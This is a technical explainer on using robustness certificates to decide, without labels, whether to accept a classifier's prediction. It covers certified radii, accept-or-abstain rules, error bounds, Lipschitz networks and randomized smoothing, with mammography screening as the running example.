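# Using robustness certificates to decide whether to trust a prediction when no labels are available

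## What a robustness certificate is, and what can be measured without labels

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. A robustness certificate proves that a classifier predicts the same class for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers began developing these proofs after they found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can change the predicted class. Computing a certificate requires the model and the input but not the correct class (the label), so an operator can check how robust each prediction is as the classifier makes it.

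Breast screening is a setting where this could matter. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European clearance for software that closes some cases without a radiologist. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the software reports the examinations that it classifies as clearly normal, and every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. The clearance, a CE mark, is permission to sell a product and has nothing to do with robustness certificates. The software acts on its prediction or passes the images to a radiologist long before anyone knows whether the prediction was correct.

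How long a label takes to arrive depends on what counts as confirmation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, used data from women who had either another screening visit 24 to 39 months later or a documented cancer within 39 months. It still found gaps in local records of interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, which used mammograms from Østfold Hospital in Norway, counted a high-scoring examination as truly negative only after two more clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Labels arrive sooner for some other clinical systems. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) gives typical delays of 24 to 72 hours for a system that predicts transfer to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for one that supports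 diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

Removing the radiologist also removes a source of labels. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss a similar scheme for the UK, where the law still requires a human signatory. They point out that the usual discrepancy audits are no longer possible once no radiologist reads the image, and suggest that radiologists instead report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reports as normal. Operators can still monitor the equipment. Vara's monitoring system tracks mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals, and returns a site to full radiologist reading when these go outside set limits. Such signals describe a site or a day, whereas a robustness certificate describes one prediction.

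### Scores, distances and attacks

A neural-network classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_k$, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the model's confidence. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest logit. If "normal" has logit 3.0 and "abnormal" 1.0, the margin is 2.0 and the confidence is 0.88. With two classes, the margin and the confidence determine each other, but with three or more, the same margin can give different confidences. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.84, and logits of 4, 2 and 2 give 0.79, though the margin is 2 both times. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88% of the time.

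Confidence is the obvious signal to use when no label is available. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for inspecting industrial surfaces, uses the predicted defect class and its softmax confidence to decide whether to accept a part, rework it, reject it or request human review.

Small changes to the input change the logits, and an attacker can search for the change that does the most damage. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a classic example in which faint noise changes a classifier's output from "panda" to "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. They add that the theory applies even when no one intends harm, because an adversarial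 change is the worst case of noise.

Whether a change to an image is small depends on the norm used to measure it, so a radius means very little unless its norm is given. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.50 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they are changed to 0.53 and 0.16. The ℓ2 norm of the change is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.04. The images within ℓ2 distance 0.04 of the original fill a disc, and those within ℓ∞ distance 0.04 fill a square around that disc. The altered image is on the edge of the square, outside the disc. The two distances can differ much more in large images. If every pixel of a grey image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels changes by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01 and the ℓ2 distance is 10.24.

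The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change, in the chosen norm, that the operator assumes an attacker can make to an image. The clean input is the image before any tampering, and the received input is the image that reaches the classifier, which may have been altered. Because ε is an assumption about the attacker, the operator can't find it by measuring the model. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that budgets in these norms are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift the whole image.

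### What a certificate asserts, and what its absence means

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the classifier predicts at input $x$. A certificate of radius $r$ at $x$ asserts that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r.$$

Mangal and colleagues call this property local robustness. Its definition does not use the true class of $x$. The exact distance from $x$ to the nearest input that receives a different class is usually infeasible to compute. The certified radius $R(x)$, the largest $r$ for which the proof succeeds, is a lower bound on that distance. An operator can get $R(x)$ from a bound on how fast the logits can change, from a layer-by-layer analysis of the network, or from a vote over the predictions on noisy copies of the input. With the vote, the guarantee holds with a stated high probability instead of for certain.

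A certifier is a program that takes $x$ and ε and returns 1 if it has proved that the prediction is the same for every input within distance ε of $x$, and 0 otherwise. It is sound if it never returns 1 wrongly. It is complete if every 0 comes with a counterexample, which is an input within ε that the model classifies differently. An incomplete certifier may return 0 because it found a counterexample, or because its method of proof was too coarse or ran out of time.

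Suppose the nearest change of class is at distance 0.30, the certified radius is 0.12, and the attack budget is 0.20. The certifier returns 0 because the certified radius is smaller than the budget, even though no attack within the budget can succeed. A result of 0 therefore means that the certifier did not prove the prediction stable, which is a much weaker claim than that the prediction is vulnerable. Complete certifiers would remove this ambiguity, but complete certification is NP-complete for common network designs, and Brau and colleagues conclude that this rules out real-time use on networks of interesting size. An operator who wants to check every prediction should expect to use an incomplete certifier.

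Robustness and the ability to prove it do not always occur together. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a model trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### Why certified accuracy needs labels

Researchers usually compare certified models by certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given radius. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

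$$\text{certified accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \underbrace{\mathbf{1}[F(x_i) = y_i]}_{\text{needs the label}} \cdot \underbrace{\mathbf{1}[R(x_i) \ge \varepsilon]}_{\text{needs no label}}$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. An operator can evaluate the condition on the radius for any input that arrives. The condition on $y_i$ has to wait, in the screening case for years.

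Without the label term, the formula gives the certified share, which is the proportion of inputs certified at ε whether or not their predictions are correct. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports this proportion as the "certified ratio", alongside certified accuracy.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, 820 of them have a certified radius of at least ε, and the classifier is right on 780 of those 820. The certified share is 82% and the certified accuracy is 78%. The accuracy among certified predictions, which *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls conditional certified accuracy, is 780/820, or 95%. Of these three figures, only the certified share can be computed without labels. It is an upper bound on certified accuracy, but the certificates don't show how far below it the certified accuracy lies.

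Some definitions of the radius also depend on labels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest change to the input that makes the output differ from the *true* class, so a misclassified input has radius zero. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise uses the label in its condition for a certificate. This is harmless on a benchmark, but in operation the system has to use the predicted class in place of the true one, and wrong predictions then get positive radii like any others. Average radii from a benchmark that sets errors to zero are therefore not comparable with those from an operating log. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that most certified guarantees presuppose labels, and they also use a measure called "stability", which does not depend on whether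 the prediction is correct.

Without labels, an operator can record the predicted class, confidence, logit margin and certified radius for each input, and can calculate the share of inputs certified at any ε of interest. *RRISE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating certified radii with little compute, describes its certification in deployment as label-free in this sense.

### Stable, unchanged by an attack, correct

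Someone who accepts a prediction would like it to be stable, unchanged by any earlier attack, and correct. A prediction is stable if no further change to the input of size up to ε alters it. It is unchanged by an earlier attack if the clean input would have received the same class. The cases below, for a classifier that sorts mammograms into "normal" and "abnormal", show that some of these properties can hold when others do not.

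| Case | Certified stable at ε | Unchanged by an attack | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched normal image, far from any change of class | yes | yes | yes |
| Untouched normal image, close to a change of class | no | yes | yes |
| Untouched image of a cancer that the model places deep among the normals | yes | yes | no |
| Image of a cancer that an attacker altered by more than ε, moving the output from "abnormal" to well inside "normal" | yes | no | no |
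| Normal image that the model had wrong until an alteration pushed it just over to the right class | no | no | yes |

In operation, only the certificate column is visible. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes stability and not correctness, because a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The missed cancer on an untouched image is such a case. For the attacked image, Cullen and colleagues observe that the certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different class, which may be the distance back to a correctly classified input. A certificate on a received input can still rule out an attack if the attacker's budget really was within the certified radius.

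Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that outputs the same class for every input, so every input has a certificate at any radius. Suppose it always outputs "normal" in a screening programme where about 97% of images are normal, the figure Constantin reports from Vara. Its certified share would be 100% and its certified accuracy about 97%, but it would miss every abnormal examination.

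### Accepting some predictions and withholding others

A system abstains when it withholds a prediction that fails a check, or passes it to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, which can be measured without labels. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, so measuring it requires labels. If the system in the numerical example accepts exactly the 820 inputs with a radius of at least ε, its coverage is 82% and its selective risk is 40 out of 820, or 4.9%.

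AUROC is the probability that a score, such as confidence or certified radius, is higher for a randomly chosen correct prediction than for a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not require a fixed threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medical studies such as Kopanitsa's instead use AUROC to compare patients who have an outcome with patients who do not.

Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information, for example when the calibration examples and all later inputs are drawn independently from the same source. Switching to a new scanner halfway through the year breaks exchangeability, and so does an attacker who tampers only with the later inputs. Many statistical guarantees require exchangeability and are marginal, meaning that they bound a failure rate averaged over inputs. A robustness certificate of the kind defined above is pointwise, meaning that it applies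 to one particular input regardless of the rest of the data.

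## What a certificate proves about an input received in operation

When an image arrives, the operator usually can't tell whether someone has tampered with it. The system can still compute a certificate for the image as received. Mangal and colleagues build a rule on this: the system accepts a prediction if the certifier proves it stable at the attack budget ε, and abstains otherwise. With $C_\varepsilon(x)$ for the certifier's output and $\perp$ for an abstention, the rule is

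$$F^{\perp}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } C_\varepsilon(x) = 1 \\ \perp & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The paper's Theorem 5.4 states that no input accepted under this rule is an adversarial example if the attacker can move an input by at most ε.

### Why the clean input had the same prediction

Write $x$ for the clean input and $\tilde{x}$ for the received one. The proof takes three steps.

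1. The system accepted $\tilde{x}$, so $F(x') = F(\tilde{x})$ for every $x'$ within distance ε of $\tilde{x}$.
2. The attacker moved the input by at most ε, so the clean input $x$ is itself within ε of $\tilde{x}$.
3. Therefore $F(x) = F(\tilde{x})$.

Suppose the perturbation budget is 0.20 and the classifier labels an incoming mammogram "normal" with a certified radius of 0.25. The clean image is unknown, but it is at most 0.20 from the one received, so the classifier would also label it "normal". If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, this conclusion holds with the same high probability as the certificate.

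In the theorem, an "adversarial example" is an altered input that the classifier assigns to a different class than the clean input. Someone may well have altered an accepted image, but the alteration did not change the prediction. If the classifier was wrong about the clean image, the accepted prediction is wrong too. The theorem doesn't cover inputs on which the system abstains, and Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make the system less useful.

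The ball in this proof is centred on the received input, whereas benchmark studies centre it on a clean test image to determine what an attacker could do to that image. An operator has only the received image, so the certified ball around it must be large enough to contain the clean one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe this as the standard use of a certificate in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. With the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the required radius is ε in both directions, because the distance from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ equals the distance from $\tilde{x}$ to $x$.

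Some attacks on text lack this symmetry. Suppose an attacker can insert up to two words into a message but can't delete any, and turns "claim your prize" into "kindly claim your prize today". Recovering the clean message requires deleting those two words. A certificate that covers only messages made by inserting up to two more words into the received one would therefore leave out the clean message, and wouldn't prove anything about whether the attack changed the prediction.

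Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set that the defender has to cover the inverse ball. If $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains everything the attacker can make from $x$, then

$$\mathcal{B}^{-1}(\tilde{x}) = \{x : \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x)\}.$$

If an attacker can insert up to $r$ words, the inverse ball consists of the texts reachable from the received text by up to $r$ deletions. If the attacker can delete instead, it consists of the texts reachable by up to $r$ insertions. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together, is symmetric, so a certificate for $r$ edits covers both attackers, but it also has to cover many more texts. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiment with a news-topic classifier, the share of articles with an edit-distance certificate fell from 89.3% for one edit to 14.6% for five.

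### Certificates on wrong and attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They state in Theorem 1 that a certificate of size ε may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence doesn't show whether anyone has attacked the input. Certified errors are not rare. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 70% of images had a certificate but only 56% were both certified and correct, so about 14% had a certificate for the wrong class.

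Cullen and colleagues' extreme case is a classifier that outputs the same class for every input, always with a score of 0.75. The usual randomized-smoothing formula turns that score into the same certified radius everywhere, about 0.67 times the standard deviation of the noise, even for an image of pure static. Mangal and colleagues' theorem holds for this classifier, but only because nothing can change its output. The example doesn't show that an attack can change a certified prediction.

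Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable, actionable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. They accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie near a decision boundary, but call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. An operator can abstain when a certificate is missing but can't infer an attack, because an untouched input may also lie near a decision boundary, or the certifier may have been too coarse.

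The two theorems are compatible once the radius is compared with the attacker's move. Suppose an attack did change the class. The clean input then has a different class from the received one, so a certificate at the received input can't extend as far as the clean input:

$$F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad R(\tilde{x}) < \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose an attacker moves an image by 0.5, crossing into the wrong class, and the received image has a certified radius of 0.3. This is an attacked, misclassified input with a valid certificate, as Cullen and colleagues describe. A system that accepts any radius above zero accepts it. A system that assumes an attack budget ε of 0.5 and requires a radius of at least ε abstains on this input and on every other input whose class was flipped within that budget. This is because the radius at a flipped input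 is always smaller than the attacker's move, which proves the heuristic about small radii in one limited form.

All of this depends on the budget ε. If the operator had set ε at 0.25, the same image would have passed, because the attacker would have exceeded the budget. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under attack if every attacker is known to stay within ε in the certified norm. Their remaining objections concern whether real attackers respect such limits and what people read into the word "guarantee".

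Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protections. Certificates can also help an attacker by revealing where a change of class cannot be found, so they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They agree that partial protection is still an improvement, but think that marketing certificates as proof of resilience will probably make people complacent and draw effort away from other defences. They support this by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, where formal guarantees can turn into advertising. They don't present data on how operators use certificates.

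Zargarbashi and colleagues make a narrower case for certificates. They argue that an operator can trust a prediction certified at a large enough radius with respect to the stated attack, because either the input is clean or the alteration had no effect. "Trust" here means only that the prediction is unchanged. Operators can avoid much of the false impression of security by recording the norm and the budget with each certificate, and by writing "no change of up to ε altered this prediction" instead of "secure".

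### From an unchanged prediction to a correct one

Brau and colleagues point out that certifying a prediction as correct would require knowing the true answer when the prediction is made, and that no current approach is close to achieving this. But the accept-or-abstain rule limits how often accepted predictions are wrong, if the operator knows the classifier's error rate on clean inputs.

Let $e$ be that error rate, counted over all clean inputs with no abstention, and let $c$ be the certified share at ε among the inputs received. Assume for now that the attacker's change leaves the true label as it was. Suppose a received input is certified at ε and the prediction is wrong. By the theorem, the clean input received the same prediction. By the assumption, it also had the same true label. So the classifier was already wrong about the clean input. Every certified error under attack is therefore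 an error that the classifier would have made without the attack, which gives

$$P(\text{certified and wrong}) \le e \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{certified}) \le \frac{e}{c}.$$

If a model has a clean error rate of 5%, it makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs. If the certified share is 60%, the system accepts 6,000 predictions. In the worst case, all 500 errors are among them, and the error rate among accepted predictions is 500/6,000, or 8.3%. If the certified share is only 10%, the system accepts 1,000 predictions, and up to 50% of them could be wrong. When the certified share $c$ is no larger than the clean error rate $e$, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't rule out that every accepted prediction is wrong.

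Any claim about errors under attack has to include the certified share. *Playing it Safe* (2019) defines adversarial error as the proportion of natural inputs that an attacker can alter so that the system misclassifies them without abstaining. A system that always abstains has an adversarial error of 0%, but it also rejects every clean input. By the argument above, the accept-or-abstain rule keeps adversarial error at or below $e$, and $c$ is the share of predictions that can still be used.

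Because $c$ is at most 1, the bound $e/c$ is never lower than $e$, so it can't show that certified predictions are more accurate than the classifier's predictions in general. Showing that takes a separate test with labels. The check is useful because it prevents an attacker within the budget from adding any accepted errors to the 500. Without it, the attacker might turn thousands of correct predictions into errors.

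The bound is also an average over all inputs. For the classifier that outputs "normal" for every mammogram, $e$ is about 3% and $c$ is 100%. The bound of 3% is correct, but all the errors are on abnormal images. An operator can apply the same calculation to groups identifiable without labels, such as clinics or scanner models, if they have labelled data from each. They can't compute the bound for women with cancer this way, because finding the certified share of that group requires knowing which women have cancer.

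The certified share comes from the incoming stream, but $e$ has to be estimated from labelled data, so it carries sampling error. If a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 labelled images, the estimate is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 6.5%. With a certified share of 60%, using 6.5% instead of 5% raises the bound from 8.3% to nearly 11%.

A change in the data is a bigger problem. If a new scanner doubles the clean error rate to 10%, the bound at a 60% certified share becomes 16.7%. The certified share may stay the same, so the operator may not notice the change until new labels arrive. The bound also fails if attackers can choose which clean inputs to submit. They could look for images that the classifier already gets wrong and send those unaltered. Every accepted prediction could then be wrong even though the certificates are valid.

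### Where a small change alters the true label

The derivation assumed that a change of up to ε never alters the true label. Mangal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly when they prove a related theorem, that certified accuracy on clean data is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε. They assume that clean inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around each clean input. The 2ε gap keeps balls around differently labelled inputs from overlapping, except perhaps at their edges.

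In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image in four image collections to the nearest training image with a different label. In every collection, the smallest distance was more than twice the attack budget that researchers usually assume.

| Collection | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
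|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude a few bad examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates. Yang and colleagues also caution that they measured only existing images, not all the images that could occur.

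That caution matters because an attacker's image need not resemble anything in the collection. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter what people see. Starting from an MNIST digit, their program found a similar-looking image of a different digit and moved the original towards it within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labels were for the same new digit.

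With a budget of 0.3, the automated changes succeeded on 21% of images and the manual ones on 26%. Yet this budget satisfies the 2ε condition on MNIST, since twice 0.3 is less than the smallest measured distance of 0.737. Separation between the images in a dataset therefore doesn't show that labels are stable around them. Similarly, for CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, or 0.098, reliably misled human labellers, even though twice that amount, 0.196, is below the measured gap of 0.212.

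Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits within a budget of 0.4, which changed the label people gave to 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand. They tested these images on a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. On the automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, they matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The certificates were mathematically valid, but the predictions stayed the same when they should have changed. The certificates were centred on the original digits, so a check centred on the altered images might have withheld some of the predictions.

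For natural photographs, whether a certified radius can cover a change that alters the correct label depends on the size of the object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 change of 19. Zargarbashi and colleagues report ImageNet certificates at radii of up to 0.75, far too small to cover such a change. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that a small ℓ2 change is enough to hide a small object. For example, erasing a lesion that covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the surrounding tissue by 0.05 in brightness takes an ℓ2 change of only 0.5. A better distance than ℓ2 would be hard to find, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task.

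Erasing the lesion can break the $e/c$ bound only if the label describes the image rather than the patient. In digit reading, the label is what the picture shows, so a comparable edit changes the correct answer and the bound can fail. In cancer screening, the label is a fact about the patient that editing the image doesn't change, so the bound holds without any assumption about how far apart the images are.

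Overlap between the classes then raises $e$ or lowers $c$. Suppose an image from a woman with cancer and one from a healthy woman lie within ε of each other. If either image is certified at ε, both receive the same prediction, so one of the predictions is wrong, which raises $e$. The classifier can avoid this error only by leaving both images uncertified, which lowers $c$.

Such pairs also occur outside image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained nearly identical examples with different labels, mostly where features had been reduced to yes-or-no values. In the worst of these five, eliminating all such pairs required removing 32% of the examples.

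## Computing a certificate for each prediction

The accept-or-abstain rule accepts a prediction only if its certified radius is at least ε, so an operator must compute the radius for each incoming image before someone needs the answer. The operator can do this by running the image once through a network with a known Lipschitz constant, by classifying many noisy copies of the image, or by tracking the range of values that each layer could produce. The methods differ in how long they take, what they require of the model, and whether their guarantee is certain.

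### Lipschitz networks

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its outputs by at most L times that distance. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits at input $x$, then in the ℓ2 norm

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert \le L \, \lVert x' - x \rVert .$$

To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the gap between the highest logit and some other logit. If the first changes by $a$ and the other by $b$, the gap changes by $|a-b|$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. A move of length $r$ therefore closes the gap by at most $\sqrt{2}Lr$. The smallest gap is the logit margin $M$, so the prediction stays the same within the radius

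$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and a margin of 1.0, the certified radius is 0.71. Because L is the same for every input, ranking predictions by radius gives the same order as ranking them by margin.

Most networks without attention layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on it is usually too large to be useful. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple bound for the whole network. If ten layers can each double a vector's length, the bound is 1,024, and a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.007. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 of the image, while a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula, that radius corresponds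 to a margin of only 0.34.

Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Training must also produce large margins, for example by penalizing any margin below $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. Once the network is trained, computing each certificate takes one forward pass, and the guarantee holds with certainty apart from rounding errors.

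The operator usually has to train a new model. Standard attention layers, which transformers rely on, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those achieved by convolutional networks.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of up to two billion parameters, built from orthogonal matrices and operations that shift features to neighbouring positions. On CIFAR-10, with extra computer-generated training images, their best model classified 92.7% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

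On ImageNet, which is harder, the largest model was right on 57.0% of images, with a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 was right on 41.0%, with a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. The best ImageNet classifiers without certificates are right about 90% of the time. The operator also has to choose ε before training, since a model trained for a large radius is less accurate across all inputs.

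### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer or a remote model that returns only a class. It replaces the classifier's prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. The certificate applies to the class that wins the vote, so the system must output that class even if the original model predicts a different one on the clean input.

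Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose the standard deviation σ of the noise and an acceptable failure probability α, often 0.001.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise to a small number of copies, classify them, and note the most common class, A.
3. Classify $n$ fresh noisy copies and count the votes $k$ for A.
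4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound $\underline{p}$ on A's true vote share, meaning its share over infinitely many copies: $\underline{p} = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\, k,\, n-k+1)$. This is a quantile of the beta distribution, and it exceeds the true share with probability at most α.
5. If $\underline{p}$ is at or below one half, abstain. Otherwise return A with the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

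The fresh copies in step 3 matter because A may have won the first vote partly by luck.

The radius formula comes from a bound on how fast a vote share can fall as the input moves. Moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If class A has a share of $p$ before the move, its share afterwards is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. The share falls to this limit in the worst case, when A's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. The limit reaches one half at $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no other class can win at a smaller distance.

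Suppose σ is 0.5 and A receives 900 of 1,000 votes. The lower bound is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the radius is 0.63, so a hundred times as much computation adds only 0.07. Extra copies help more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which sets a ceiling on the radius:

| Copies, all voting for the same class | Lower bound on vote share | Largest possible radius (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001) |
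|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

This ceiling appears in the results of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which used 10,000 copies. With σ = 0.5, an ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 52.4% at radius 1.0 and 34.8% at radius 1.5, but zero at radius 2.0. Doubling σ doubles the ceiling, and with σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose to 24.0%. But the added noise also made images harder to classify, and accuracy at radius zero fell from 74.4% to 56.0%.

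Sun and colleagues' method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ for each input, which takes about 60% longer. An operator with a single attack budget may not need to vary the noise level this way. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 gave higher certified accuracy than this method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing certified more than twice as many correct predictions as Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network (52.4% against 22.4%). The results on CIFAR-10 are much closer. Sun and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 for smoothing with σ = 0.25, and the Lipschitz network reaches 55.8% at radius 0.42. The Lipschitz network is more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

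#### Preparing the model for noise

The guarantee holds for any classifier, but one trained without noisy images will rarely produce a clear majority for the right class. In Lin and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.5, training on noisy images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 4.8% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 52.7% on ImageNet.

An operator who can't retrain the model can put a denoiser in front of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict the noise in a noisy picture. The system matches the diffusion model's noise level to σ, removes the predicted noise in one step, and passes the result to the classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as one classifier. However,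 Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as σ grows, so they retrain the classifier on images whose denoising errors confuse it most.

#### Using the votes for the runner-up

The usual formula treats every vote not cast for A as if it went to a single rival. If A has 45% of the votes and the strongest rival has 10%, the procedure abstains even though A is well ahead. A formula that uses both shares avoids this:

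$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{q})\bigr],$$

where $\underline{p}$ is again a lower bound on A's share and $\overline{q}$ is an upper bound on the strongest rival's. With σ = 0.5, true shares of 45% and 10% would give a radius of 0.29.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that some earlier work calculated these bounds incorrectly. It gave each of the two bounds a failure probability of α/2, which is invalid when the same votes also determine which class is the runner-up. A valid method bounds the share of every class and divides α equally among the bounds. With α = 0.001 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each bound gets a failure probability of 0.000001. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of votes to group the unlikely classes together, so they need fewer bounds and each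 can have a larger failure probability.

### The cost of sampling, and stopping early

Cohen and colleagues' original 2019 procedure took about 110 seconds per image on a single graphics card, according to *RRISE*. With 100,000 copies on newer A100 cards, Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image and 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. A small network on a Raspberry Pi 4 took 690.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Denoising makes every vote slower, and with it Sun and colleagues needed 14.07 seconds for only 10,000 copies.

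Whether this is too slow depends on how soon the prediction is needed. Two minutes per frame is too slow for a vehicle's camera. A screening programme with 2,000 images a day, at 123.5 seconds each, would need about 69 hours of computing a day, or three graphics cards running continuously. At a failure probability of 0.001 per image, it should also expect up to two faulty certificates a day on average.

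The rule from the previous section depends only on whether the radius reaches ε, which is often clear after relatively few votes. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the lower bound on the vote share must reach $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69. At a failure probability of 0.001, 84 votes out of 100 are enough.

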